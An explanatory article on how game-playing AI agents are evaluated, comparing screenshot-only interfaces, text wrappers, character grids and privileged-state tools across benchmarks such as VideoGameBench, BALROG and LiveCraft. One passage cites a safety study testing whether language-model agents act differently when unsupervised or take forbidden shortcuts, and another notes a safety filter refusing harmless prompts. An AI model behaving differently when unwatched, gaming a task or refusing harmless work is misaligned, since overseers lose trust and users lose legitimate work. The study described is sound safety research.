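# What Game-Playing AI Agents Are Shown: Screenshots, Structured Text and Withheld Maps in Evaluation

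## What a game-playing agent is shown, and who decides

A game-playing AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses the moves in a video game. Researchers build such agents largely to test the model, since games cost little to run, can restart from the same position any number of times, and record exactly how far a player got. The model interacts with the game only through other software, which sends it information each turn. The people who write that software decide whether to send a picture of the screen, a written description of it, the coordinates of every object in the game's world, or something else.

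### The loop of observation and action

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, divides each turn into eight steps. The software captures a screenshot, pauses the game if the experiment calls for it, and sends the model the screenshot with a prompt containing the rules, controls and task. It then resumes the game, translates the model's reply into a legal key press or mouse action, and executes it. Finally, it records the game's internal variables and uses them to measure progress on the task and determine whether to stop. The agent gets at most 100 actions per task.

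*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Minecraft, an open-world game of gathering, building and fighting. In its main setting, the world keeps running while the model thinks. The model calls one tool to get a 960-by-540-pixel screenshot and another to hold keys, click or turn the camera for up to 400 game ticks, or about 20 seconds.

The game state is everything the game program holds at one moment, including what no player can see. The observation is the part of it the agent receives on a given turn, in whatever form, and the observation interface is the fixed rule that produces the observation from the game state. The harness is the wider software around the model, which supplies observations, tools, memory and controls. Researchers disagree about how much of the harness belongs in a fair test.

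The kind of model limits the choice of interface. A language model takes in and produces only text, so it cannot work on raw pixels. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a picture must first pass through a translator, such as an object detector whose output becomes a line like "a key on the floor, a locked door ahead". A multimodal model accepts both images and text, so it can take the screenshot directly. If a benchmark offers only screenshots, text-only models cannot use it unless somebody adds a translator, and their scores then depend partly on how good the translator is.

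### Partial observability

In most video games, the state contains more information than the observation. Decision theory calls this partial observability and has a compact notation for it.

Write s for the game state and o for the observation. The interface is then a probability distribution O(o|s): the probability that the agent receives o when the game is in state s. Game benchmarks usually leave chance out of it, so that a given state always yields the same screenshot or the same text. *Read More, Think More* (2026), which applies the formalism to language-model agents on the web, accordingly computes each observation from the state with a plain function. The agent chooses its action a with a policy π(a|h), a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the history h. At turn t the history is everything the agent has received and done so far:

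h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

The policy does not take the state s as an input. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that an action's effects can depend on any aspect of the state, but the agent can choose the action based only on what it observes and remembers. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) states the same fact in terms of probability, with the action independent of the current state given the history.

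Suppose a character stands on open grass on a small farm, with a tree three tiles to the west. The task is to buy seeds at a shop that is off the screen, some way to the east. A second farm is identical except that its shop is off the screen to the north. On the first turn, the two screenshots match pixel for pixel. Both farms give the agent the same history, so it must treat them alike, and it cannot work out from the screenshot where the shop is. It has to explore to find the shop, unless it happens to remember the game's map from its training data.

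Suppose the agent looks for the shop, finds it on turn 10, and walks back for its purse. On turn 30 the screenshot again contains no shop, but the history does. The best policy under partial observability therefore typically depends on the entire history, not just the latest observation, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the formal model behind this notation.) Real harnesses shorten the history. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six game environments, keeps the last 16 observations, and its runs with images include a picture only for the current turn. Under that rule, the model would no longer receive the turn 10 observation of the shop on turn 30.

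The notation also covers two extremes. An agent has full observability if the observation is always the state itself, which is nearly the case for a chess program that receives the whole board. If every state produces the same observation, the agent plays blind and can only follow a plan fixed in advance. Game benchmarks fall between these extremes, and the observation interface determines how much of the state the agent can observe.

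### One farm, five observations

A screenshot might show grass, a character, a tree and perhaps a strip of icons for health and energy, all without labels. The agent has to recognise the tree, judge exactly how many tiles away it is, and read the energy bar. The designer still decides some of what the agent sees, because the camera and the resolution determine how much land fits in the frame and how small a tree can appear.

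The same moment as structured text, meaning game state written out as labelled fields, lists or a character grid, might read:

```
health: 100
energy: 270
money: 500
time: 9:00 AM
holding: axe
facing: west
nearby: tree, 3 tiles west
```

*StarDojo* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses fields much like these for the farming game Stardew Valley. In one of the BALROG games, a simple survival world, the model is given its health, food, drink and energy as numbers out of nine, followed by lines such as "tree 3 steps to your north-west". The software has already recognised the tree and measured the distance. The list also helps in a less obvious way, because it contains only details that somebody thought worth including, while a player looking at the picture must work out which of many details matter.

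The same selection can also remove information the agent needs. Hu and colleagues warn that symbolic fields may lose textures, spatial relations and small visual cues, so if the fence has a gap and the code has no field for gaps, the agent cannot know about it. *Orak* (2025) shows how much of the agent's information the designer controls. For *Her Story*, a game about searching a database of police interview clips, the benchmark's code logs the game's internal state and condenses it into a text summary that includes details such as how many clips contain the keyword the player typed.

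A character grid keeps the layout and drops the picture:

```
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
T . . @ . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
```

An agent that knows T means tree and @ means itself no longer has to recognise anything, but it does have to count tiles. The grid also shows that the tiles between the agent and the tree are empty, which the line "tree, 3 tiles west" did not. Paglieri and colleagues add a map like this to the text for their two most complex environments, NetHack and the smaller, related MiniHack.

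How much ground an observation covers is a separate decision from its form. The grid above is a local view, a block of seven tiles by seven centred on the character. The tree is at its edge. If the tree were one tile farther west, it would be missing from the grid, although a human player would still see it on the screen. A local view can thus give the agent less information than the picture does, though in a form that is easier to read. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a view in a text-only grid game. The agent is given its surroundings, the direction it faces, its energy, keys and score, but not the full map, so it has to find anything farther away itself.

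A whole-map list removes that job:

```
you: (12, 20)
tree: (9, 20)
shop entrance: (41, 20)
```

This is map-level information, the positions of things across the whole map, including places the agent has never visited. The two farms that looked identical now differ in their third line. The agent can reach the shop by doing one subtraction and walking 29 tiles east. In a test of whether the agent can explore, the third line is shortcut information, because it lets the agent score without exploring. In a test of whether the agent can budget its money across a season, the same line may do no harm, and it saves the agent a lot of wandering.

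Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a real list of this type from *ROAR*, a shooting game in which agents collect coins while turrets fire at them. Their example text observation gives the coordinates of 14 coins and 16 turrets, along with each turret's health and barrel direction. At most part of this list is privileged state, meaning state that an ordinary player could not perceive. The game's own minimap shows coins and turrets to anyone who opens it, so their rough positions are public and the list mainly saves the agent from reading a map. But the minimap does not show exact coordinates or the health of a turret on the far side of the arena.

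The choice between showing an agent the picture and showing it the data behind the picture is older than language models. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) had learning programs play Atari 2600 games from either the 160-by-210-pixel screen or the console's 1,024 bits of memory. To their surprise, the memory-based learner did not outperform the image-based ones. *TextAtari* (2025) turns labelled values from that memory into written descriptions for language models.

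### Why the verifier may read everything

Recent benchmarks score the agent with a verifier, a program that reads the full game state without showing it to the agent. The LiveCraft verifier checks the player's inventory, position and advancements (the game's built-in achievements) directly in the game's data. Ouyang and colleagues add a script to each of their 34 browser games to expose variables such as score, coordinates and lives, 233 in total. They prefer this to running text recognition on the screenshots or asking a second model to judge the play, because both methods make reading errors that end up in the score.

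The scorer can safely use a map that is withheld from the agent, because information can influence the agent only by entering the history h. The verifier computes a score from s and writes it to a results file, without sending anything back to the agent. On the farm, it needs the shop's coordinates to tell whether the character is standing inside, and the inventory to count the seeds. One of the LiveCraft maps gives credit for reaching twelve points across three mazes. The verifier needs exact positions to score this reliably, while the agent still has to find its way from what it sees. If the harness repeats the verifier's output to the model, the separation is lost, because that output becomes part of the observation.

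Full access also allows partial credit. In GameWorld, progress on a task is

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. An agent told to gather ten logs that starts with none and gets four earns 0.4, where a plain pass or fail would record the same zero as for an agent that never found a tree.

A verifier of this kind measures outcomes exactly but can't determine their causes. It can confirm from seeds in the inventory that the agent bought them, but not whether the agent searched for the shop, remembered it, or read its address off a list.

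### The abilities a score mixes together

If a run ends without seeds, the verifier records a zero whatever the cause. The failure may be one of perception, if the agent had the shop in view but took it for a barn, or of exploration, if it circled the same field all day without trying a new direction. It may be one of memory, if the agent passed the shop in the morning but had lost track of it by noon, or of decision, if it knew where the shop was but spent its money on something else first. It may also be one of control, which is turning an intention into accurate key presses, if the agent chose correctly but kept walking into the doorframe.

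Benchmark designers divide the list in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues sort failures into perception, fine-grained action, long-horizon memory and failure to follow instructions. Paglieri and colleagues list the skills each game demands, including navigation, exploration, resource management and long-term planning. Some of these skills combine several abilities. Navigation on the farm, for example, draws on perception, memory and control. Even the categories in the simpler list can be hard to tell apart, since an agent walking in circles may have forgotten the place or never recognised it.

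The observation interface changes how much each skill counts toward the score. With the whole-map list, the farm task no longer tests exploration and barely tests memory. With the written fields, it tests little perception, so the score depends more on the remaining skills. On LiveCraft's eight survival stages, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 30.3 out of 100 with screenshots, keyboard and mouse, and 51.2 with a set of basic tools. In both cases the world ran in real time and each task was run once. But the tools replaced the screenshots with written state, supplied a remembered map and notes, and replaced key presses with commands such as mining a block. Perception, memory and control all became easier together, so the gain of about 21 points cannot be credited to any one of them.

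To interpret any benchmark score, readers need to know which of these abilities it measures and which the observation interface already supplies. This is true whether or not the benchmark's designers changed the interface on purpose.

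## The case for showing only the screen

One way to leave all the work of playing to the agent is to give it only what a human player gets. Supporters of this approach want the agent to receive the frames the game draws, act through the same buttons, keys or mouse as a human, and learn everything else by playing. On the small farm, the agent would get a picture of grass and a tree, and would have to walk until the shop came into view to learn where it is.

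*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) has one of the strictest screen-only rules. It allows raw frames and a basic description of the game's objectives and controls. It forbids anything read from the game's memory, as well as text and overlays derived from the visible screen, even though these contain nothing a player couldn't see. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can interpret a picture, and a program that labelled the picture first would do part of that job.

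### The human player as the standard

Designers of commercial games set the difficulty for people looking at a screen, so human play offers a ready-made yardstick. Zhang and colleagues build it into their scoring. For each game they take a video walkthrough by a human player and pick out frames that mark the end of a level or stage. Software reduces each of these frames to a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that barely changes when the picture barely changes. It does the same for every frame of the agent's game and counts the bits that differ. If the count falls below a threshold, the agent has reached that checkpoint. Its score is then

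score = time of the furthest checkpoint in the walkthrough / length of the walkthrough

A score of 5% means the agent got as far as the person did in the first 5% of the video, however long the agent took. If the agent also received a list of coordinates, the comparison would be unfair to the person, who had to search.

Human players can test the interface too. Zhang and colleagues had someone complete the first levels of a few games with only the information available to the model, so missing information can't explain a model's failure on those levels.

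A bare interface also makes it clearer how much of a score comes from the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a 2025 livestream, but in VideoGameBench it did not reach the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal, a very similar game. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the special tools and overlays for navigation and memory in the livestream's harness. The livestream's developer also changed the software several times during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions, so the victory alone doesn't show how much credit Gemini deserves. Zhang and colleagues still find such runs useful as an upper bound, because they indicate which abilities a general agent would need.

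Many games also have no programming interface, meaning a set of commands through which outside software can query or control the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents wrote 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets code control a Minecraft player, and killed the game's final boss after 27 hours and 14 minutes. For a game with no such library, someone would have to write one. A screen-only agent does not need one, since every video game draws a picture and accepts input. This allowed Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, to assemble PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 independent games made with many different engines.

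Another reason to show only the screen is the available training data. *NitroGen*, a model that turns game frames into gamepad actions, was trained on 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. Such videos record what the player saw, but not the game's internal variables.

The portability argument is weaker for a studio testing its own game, since the studio can read the game state at any time. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, a playtesting agent that works mainly from privileged state and requests screenshots only when needed. Its developers can assemble it from existing models, even for an unreleased game. They contrast it with Lumine, a screen-only agent that needed a specially trained model to work the controls, though they grant that Lumine is better suited to testing fast combat.

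### From one checkpoint to finished games

In 2025, models made almost no progress under these rules. The VideoGameBench test set has ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal, and Zhang and colleagues keep three of the ten secret so that nobody can build an agent specifically for them. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% overall. Each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, and scored zero on the other nine games.

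Slow replies were part of the trouble, because most of the games kept moving while the model worked out its answer, and its action often arrived too late to make sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore made VideoGameBench Lite, which uses three of the ten games and pauses them while the model thinks. The top score there was 1.6%, about three times the top score on the full benchmark, but Gemini and Claude had only reached the same Kirby checkpoint again, and their scores rose because the average covered three games instead of ten. GPT-4o did gain a checkpoint from the pause. When Zhang and colleagues scored the runs by hand on a finer scale, every model did considerably better with the pause, though none got past the opening of a game.

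When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of one of the original Pokémon games, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. It added that earlier Claude models had needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon. The best VideoGameBench result on a Pokémon game had been GPT-4o's, which completed 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal.

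The claim came with a 52-second time-lapse of the run. In the caption, Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts or button presses, the playing time, or how the model kept notes during such a long game. These details affect how impressive the result is. A model that finishes on its first attempt is a better player than one that finishes once in twenty, and a summary written by the harness every few minutes would help the model substantially even if it contained no map. An independent replication can show whether the result holds up, but not how much Claude's prior knowledge of FireRed contributed to it. Pokémon also suits a slow model, because its battles wait for the player.

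In September, *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the screen-only rule to a wider set of games. The agent gets raw frames and seven buttons. Its project page rules out any "observation engineering", so that agents "see the game as humans do". The main test has 500 short tasks, such as fishing for a Pokémon or setting off a switch with a bomb, across ten Game Boy games. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3%. The models handled menus fairly well but often failed at walking up to a character or object and interacting with it. No model managed more than 22% on Deja Vu, a point-and-click detective series.

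Ashok and colleagues call these frontier models, but the three commercial ones (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) come from their companies' smaller, cheaper lines. The 49.3% is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could do from the screen in 2026. In a second test, an agent with dedicated memory and three levels of planning had to play through two fan-made Pokémon games, but failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either. Claude Fable 5 did much better in FireRed, perhaps because it is a stronger model, or because far more people have written about FireRed.

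In PlaySuite, which followed in October, Varghese and colleagues tested fourteen open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, on little-known games that a model is unlikely to have memorised. The models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. The study included no proprietary systems, so its result does not conflict with Anthropic's.

PlaySuite also has to score thousands of games that share no scoring system. Ouyang and colleagues could add a script to each of their 34 browser games to read the score directly, but doing that by hand for 5,734 games is impractical. PlaySuite instead passes a video of each run, at one frame per second, to a second model, which looks for visible milestones. A fixed rule turns these into one of five levels, from no progress to completion. The model's rating fell within one level of a human's in 90.4% of comparisons, against 93.0%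 between two humans. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a five-level scale, so the average over many games is more reliable than the rating of any one run.

The FireRed, GameBoyWorlds and PlaySuite results mostly concern models that had not been trained on the particular game's controls. *Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, instead describes an agent trained in Genshin Impact, a large open-world fantasy game. The agent takes in five frames a second and sends 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second. It completed a five-hour storyline in the game about as efficiently as a person.

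Its successor finished much longer games. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports that the agent completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23, in real time and from raw pixels. Its developers had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares the Cyberpunk time with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players. The screen-only rule is supposed to allow such comparisons, but this one calls for some care because the human figure averages over many players, some of whom presumably stopped to look around, and the developers published no retry counts or per-game success rates with their times.

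Cyberpunk 2077 was apparently among the training games, so its expansion, Phantom Liberty, is better evidence that the method generalises. The expansion has its own story, and the agent completed it too, without having seen it in training. The agent also made hours of progress in other unseen games. Lumine 2 still depends on engineers' work in gathering data, training the controls and designing the memory, so the result belongs to a specialised player, not to a general model used without that preparation.

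### What "screen only" leaves open

Two benchmarks can both promise raw frames and still give their agents quite different games to play.

| Set-up | Picture | Does the game wait? | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench | One frame, half a second after each action | No | The last few frames and written notes |
| VideoGameBench Lite | The latest frame on Game Boy, or five frames 0.1 seconds apart on MS-DOS | Yes | The same |
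| PlaySuite | One frame per step | Yes | A text record of up to ten past steps |
| Lumine 2 | Five 720p frames a second | No | 24 seconds of recent history and several minutes of earlier reasoning |

Resolution determines whether small print and distant objects are visible. A person can lean towards the monitor, but a model that receives a shrunken frame cannot recover the missing detail. Frame rate matters most when things move. An agent cannot tell from a single still whether a fireball is approaching or flying away, but five frames a tenth of a second apart make the direction obvious. An enemy may also appear and vanish between two PlaySuite steps without being in any frame the model receives.

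Pausing differs more clearly from how people play. A person can pause Doom II to think but normally aims and dodges while the demons are moving, whereas VideoGameBench Lite stops the game before every action. Varghese and colleagues pause so that each action applies to the situation the model actually observed, and so that a slow server does not lower the score. That is sensible if they want to measure decisions, but a score from a paused action game should not be compared directly with a human score from real-time play. LiveCraft, the Minecraft benchmark, does not pause the game before each action.

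Memory is harder to settle by comparison with a human player, because people remember what they saw a minute ago without help from the interface, while a model's memory has to be designed. In Ashok and colleagues' tests, one copy of the model plans and corrects errors while another presses buttons and describes how the screen changed after each press. They chose this setup after trying several designs, and found that keeping past pictures in the history worked better than the alternatives. The setup follows their rule on observations, but it is still engineering that affects the score. Lumine 2 has a 24-second history, so its only record of a shop it passed a minute ago is whatever its earlier reasoning noted. Zou reports that memory and learning from recent experience now cause more of the agent's recurring failures than control does.

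Instructions vary as well. Zhang and colleagues tell the model what each button does. PlaySuite gives the model whatever instructions the game's developer wrote, which may be none, and some general advice on when to use the keyboard or the mouse. The model then has to work out the controls by trying them. Human players also differ in how much they know at the start, depending on whether they read the manual.

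VideoGameBench forbids the harness to draw a map of places the agent has visited, but if the agent opens the game's own map, it receives that map as a raw frame like any other. Cyberpunk 2077 draws a small map in the corner of the screen with a route to the next objective. An agent that follows the route, as most people do, hardly has to explore. Lumine 2's 23.7 hours are therefore good evidence that it can follow directions, fight and keep going, but weak evidence that it could find an unmarked shop on a farm. Anthropic's phrase "no maps" is also ambiguous, because FireRed includes a Town Map that the player can open, and the announcement's caption does not make clear whether Claude was allowed to use it. A benchmark designer who wants to test exploration from the screen has to choose games without such maps or forbid the agent to open them.

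Human parity is only approximate in any case. People hear footsteps and alarms, for instance, while all four set-ups in the table are silent.

### Misreading or choosing badly

Critics of screen-only testing point out that an agent's failures are hard to explain, since a score of zero doesn't show whether the agent misread the screen or chose a bad action. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know which happened, because better vision will not help an agent that plans badly.

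Defenders of screen-only testing can answer that the test measures how well a model plays the game, which includes reading the screen. A person who mistakes the shop for a barn also fails to get seeds, and their score isn't adjusted for the mistake. If the model will eventually operate ordinary software from the screen, its users will care whether it gets the job done, and a misread button will hurt them as much as a bad plan.

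Researchers can also look for the causes of failures after the run. PlaySuite's standard prompt has the model write down what it observes and why it chose each action. Zhang and colleagues read such records and found some failures with clear causes. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash spent all its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead, a failure of perception. GPT-4o deleted its notes on where it had been and then walked back and forth between the same areas, a failure of memory. Ashok and colleagues had a coding agent sort Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures by type and checked some of the agent's labels by hand. The model consistently had trouble judging exact positions on the screen and timing its actions.

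Other cases remain ambiguous even with the record available. At the start of The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, the hero stands in a room whose door is at the bottom of the screen. Every model in VideoGameBench noted where the door was and then kept pressing "down", wherever the hero was standing. Zhang and colleagues class this as a gap between knowing and doing. It could equally be a perceptual failure, if the models saw the door correctly but misjudged the hero's position relative to it. A model's description of the screen is also an imperfect guide to what it perceived.

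Simpler games can help narrow down why models do badly in the full games. Zhang and colleagues built three, in which the player clicks on markers, drags a marker along a path or steers one through mazes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit all ten click targets, solved eight of ten mazes and managed one of ten drags. Gemini 2.5 Pro also hit all ten targets, but solved only five mazes and managed no drags. Both models could evidently find an object on a plain screen and point to it accurately, so a general inability to locate things cannot explain their near-zero scores in the full games. These tests don't show whether the models could do the same in the clutter of Doom II.

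The objection also matters less as agents improve. If an agent finishes Cyberpunk 2077 from pixels, it has seen, remembered, decided and acted well enough to do so, and there is no failure to explain. The objection still holds for the scores of zero in 2025 and for the half of the GameBoyWorlds tasks that Gemini 3.6 Flash could not do. The direct way to find out why the models could not leave the first room of Link's Awakening is to tell them in words where the hero is standing and see whether they then walk to the door.

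## The case for describing the game in text

Some researchers prefer structured text to screenshots when they want to test decisions, mainly because they can then rule out misread images as the cause of a mistake. For example, a model might be given text stating that the door is two tiles down and one to the left, yet keep pressing "down" until the hero is stuck against the wall. Text also works with models that cannot process images, usually costs less, and is always the same for the same game state.

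*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the game in text for a safety test. It uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny games built to reveal unsafe behaviour, such as an agent acting differently when its supervisor is absent. The software can output each state as a grid of integers, a grid of characters or a coloured picture, and the experimenters gave their language model the characters. They cite OpenAI's o3, which did well on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark when it received them as text. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in such a test, the experimenters need to know that it didn't mistake the tile for ordinary floor.

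When a game is described only in text, an agent can't fail by misreading a picture, although it can still overlook a line. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, part of the BALROG suite of six game environments, the agent searches a 40-room house for a coin by typing commands. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Paglieri and colleagues saw agents return to rooms they had already searched while missing whole areas, so the failure was one of exploration or memory. In NetHack, GPT-4o often climbed the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game at once, even though it answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately what those stairs do. Link's Awakening showed a similar gap between knowing and doing, but there the model might have misread the picture.

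Text also lets more models take part. In 2024, twelve models played BALROG from text and only seven played the version with images. Llama 3.1 70B, which cannot process images, came third on text. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same text interface to study memory in Qwen2.5-32B, another text-only model. The study left the model that chose the game actions unchanged and improved only how the agent kept notes. The agent's progress in Crafter, BALROG's survival game, rose from 25.0% to 51.4%. Since the text interface stayed the same, better perception cannot account for the gain.

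### How a text wrapper works

A text wrapper is a program that sits between the game and the model. It reads the game's internal arrays, which use a number for each kind of tile, creature or item. It discards whatever is outside the character's view, then looks up the name for each remaining number and calculates its position relative to the character. It puts the name and position into a sentence template and adds details such as health and inventory.

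The wrapper for BabyAI, a simple game of rooms, keys and doors, has three templates. One covers keys, balls, boxes and walls ("You see a …"), another covers doors and whether they are open, and the third covers the object the agent is carrying. Empty floor gets no sentence. Positions depend on which way the agent faces. If d is the offset from the agent to an object, f is a step of one tile in the direction it faces and r is a step of one tile to its right, then

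steps forward = d · f
steps right = d · r

where the dot multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. Take a key one tile east and two tiles north of an agent facing north. The key is one step right and two steps forward. If the agent turns right to face east, the same key is one step forward and two steps left. The agent has to realise that the key has not moved.

In Crafter, the wrapper uses compass directions, which do not change when the character turns. A sample observation lists grass one step west, a cow three steps west and a tree three steps north-west, then states what the character is facing. The agent needs to know this because a single action collects, drinks or attacks whatever is in front of the character. Each kind of thing appears once in the sample, presumably at its nearest tile, so the agent would not learn about a second cow. The character can't move diagonally,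 so a tree "three steps to your north-west" could be two tiles west and one north, or one west and two north.

Paglieri and colleagues wrote their own wrapper for Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks around. The wrapper gives precise positions using both horizontal and vertical offsets, as in "1 step to the left and 1 step up", and lists the rules currently in force. It omits the edges of the grid, so an agent using text alone may learn about an edge only by running into it.

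NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, needs a more elaborate wrapper, which converts the game's symbol codes, status numbers, inventory and on-screen message into descriptions. Paglieri and colleagues add the character map because they considered descriptions alone inadequate for a game not meant to be played only through language. In a narrow corridor, for instance, a player has to see where the walls are to avoid being surrounded. To limit the prompt's length, they keep old messages and descriptions but drop old inventories and statistics, which matter only on the current turn. MiniHack uses the same wrapper for smaller challenges in the NetHack engine, such as mazes, box-pushing puzzles and a river of lava. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also applies the wrapper to both games.

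### A list or a grid

The layout of the text can matter more than the choice between text and pictures. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Craftax, a larger version of Crafter with nine floors, by showing models the same nine-by-eleven-tile view in three forms. Craftax's own text output lists each of the 99 tiles separately, with entries such as "-3, -1: tree". GlyphBench's alternative is a grid with one character per tile and a legend, and the third form is the game's picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with the list, 3.7% with the picture and 11.4% with the grid, averaged over five games each. Two sister models also did best with the grid. In a single run with the grid, the stronger GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4%.

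A model given the list has to rebuild the map from coordinates before it can plan a route. The grid shows the layout directly but omits some details that the list contains. For example, grass and path share a symbol, and a creature hides the ground beneath it. Layout may not explain the whole difference, because the grid also came with the character's absolute row and column, which the list lacks, and the harness in these runs stored landmarks by row and column.

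Creus Castanyer and colleagues also replaced BALROG's wrappers with grids in four games and tested five models on each. Average progress rose in 12 of the 20 combinations of game and model, stayed the same in five and fell in three. All five models improved in Crafter. GPT-6 Astra's MiniHack score rose from 65% to 85%, but the original wrapper for that game already included a character map, so the gain came from drawing the map differently. In *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 small grid-based tasks, Creus Castanyer, Berseth and colleagues likewise found that language models did better with character grids than with prose. The two teams overlap, so the results are not fully independent.

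Text grids suit games that already take place on tiles. *VisGym* (2026) converted four visual puzzles to text characters, and GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high as with images. However, on a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did much better with the picture. The text version drew large digits out of many small characters, and the irregular shapes were hard to read.

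### BALROG with a picture added

BALROG's visual condition keeps the text and adds a picture of the current turn. Paglieri and colleagues describe one exception, NetHack, where the picture replaces the character map but the descriptions remain.

Their published averages are not quite comparable, because the text average covers six games and the average with pictures covers five. TextWorld has no picture to add. The Gemini models also scored zero on TextWorld, since Google's safety filter kept flagging harmless prompts as unsafe. As a result, Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to improve from 21.0% to 25.8% when it gets pictures. Leaving TextWorld out of the text average removes nearly all of that gain:

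| Model | Text alone | Text plus image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |

Five of the seven models did worse when given the picture as well as the descriptions. Paglieri and colleagues suspected that the flat, tiled graphics were unfamiliar, so they redrew Crafter with three-dimensional Minecraft models. Six of the seven scored even lower, some by less than the margin of error. The researchers suggest that Claude did better because Anthropic had trained it to operate a computer from screenshots.

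The comparison cannot show how well these models would have played from pictures alone. A model that ignored the picture would have scored about the same with or without it, and one that could barely interpret it could still have relied on the text. The results show that adding a picture often made the 2024 models play worse. That supports sending text to those models but is weak evidence about whether later ones still need it.

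Newer models have surpassed the 2024 scores. The best results from text that year were 33.1% in Crafter, 15.0% in MiniHack and 1.6% in NetHack. By July 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, the BALROG leaderboard listed Gemini 3 Pro at 57.3%, 40.0% and 6.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher still in MiniHack, reaching 65% with the original wrapper. NetHack remains far from solved. Its scoring converts how deep the agent gets and how experienced its character becomes into the chance that a human player at that stage went on to win.

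### Cost, repetition and Buddy

Paglieri and colleagues sent only one picture at a time because of cost. Text can also be expensive. They estimate that a single human game of NetHack, written out as an example for the model, can take more than 700,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for). The length of the text depends heavily on the wrapper, since a list of 99 tiles is far longer than a grid of 99 characters.

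Repeatability gives text little advantage over screenshots, because most games draw exactly the same picture for the same state, just as a wrapper returns exactly the same words. It does give a wrapper's text an advantage over descriptions of the screen by a second model, which may word the same scene differently each time. Starting all agents from the same positions matters more for a fair comparison. Agentick fixes 25 starting positions for each task and difficulty level, whether the agent receives text or pixels.

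Buddy, the playtesting agent from the game company Riot Games, makes fuller use of structured state. The model calls commands, known as tools, to get information: one returns nearby characters, another nearby items, and a third the inventory and quest progress. When Buddy tries to walk somewhere, the game reports whether it arrived or what went wrong. Its developers chose a small search radius. They contrast this with a Minecraft tool that can find iron ore 20 blocks underground, which no human player could see.

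In tests, Buddy played Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game that no model could have read about. Its only instruction was to "win the game", and it completed the required quests in 12 of 13 attempts across five models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the median cost was $0.69 a run. The character was invincible and won every fight instantly, so these runs tested exploration, conversation and planning but not combat.

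A coding agent can also turn the record of a successful run into a test that runs without a model. The test is a script of named actions and conditions, such as checking that a quest is complete. One such script replayed the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Early versions failed when they stored the coordinates of characters who move around, but the coding agent could find and fix these errors by checking the script against the game state.

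Even so, *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* calls a method without pictures impractical, because the state often does not make clear what is happening on the screen. Buddy typically requests a screenshot when it gets stuck. Some faults are also purely visual, such as a floating object or a character with the wrong appearance. An item list might give a chest's position correctly but not show that the chest is hanging in the air. The developers planted 48 faults, some of them visual, in a set of test quests. Buddy found 31 with GPT-6 Astra and the same number with Gemini 4 Argon.

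### How much of the task the wrapper does

Some games are already in text and need no wrapper. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) uses 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a place and types a command in ordinary English. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions, and the model must keep track of a long session without outside tools. The model reads the same text that was written for human players, so for these games text meets the screen-only camp's own standard of showing an agent what a person would see.

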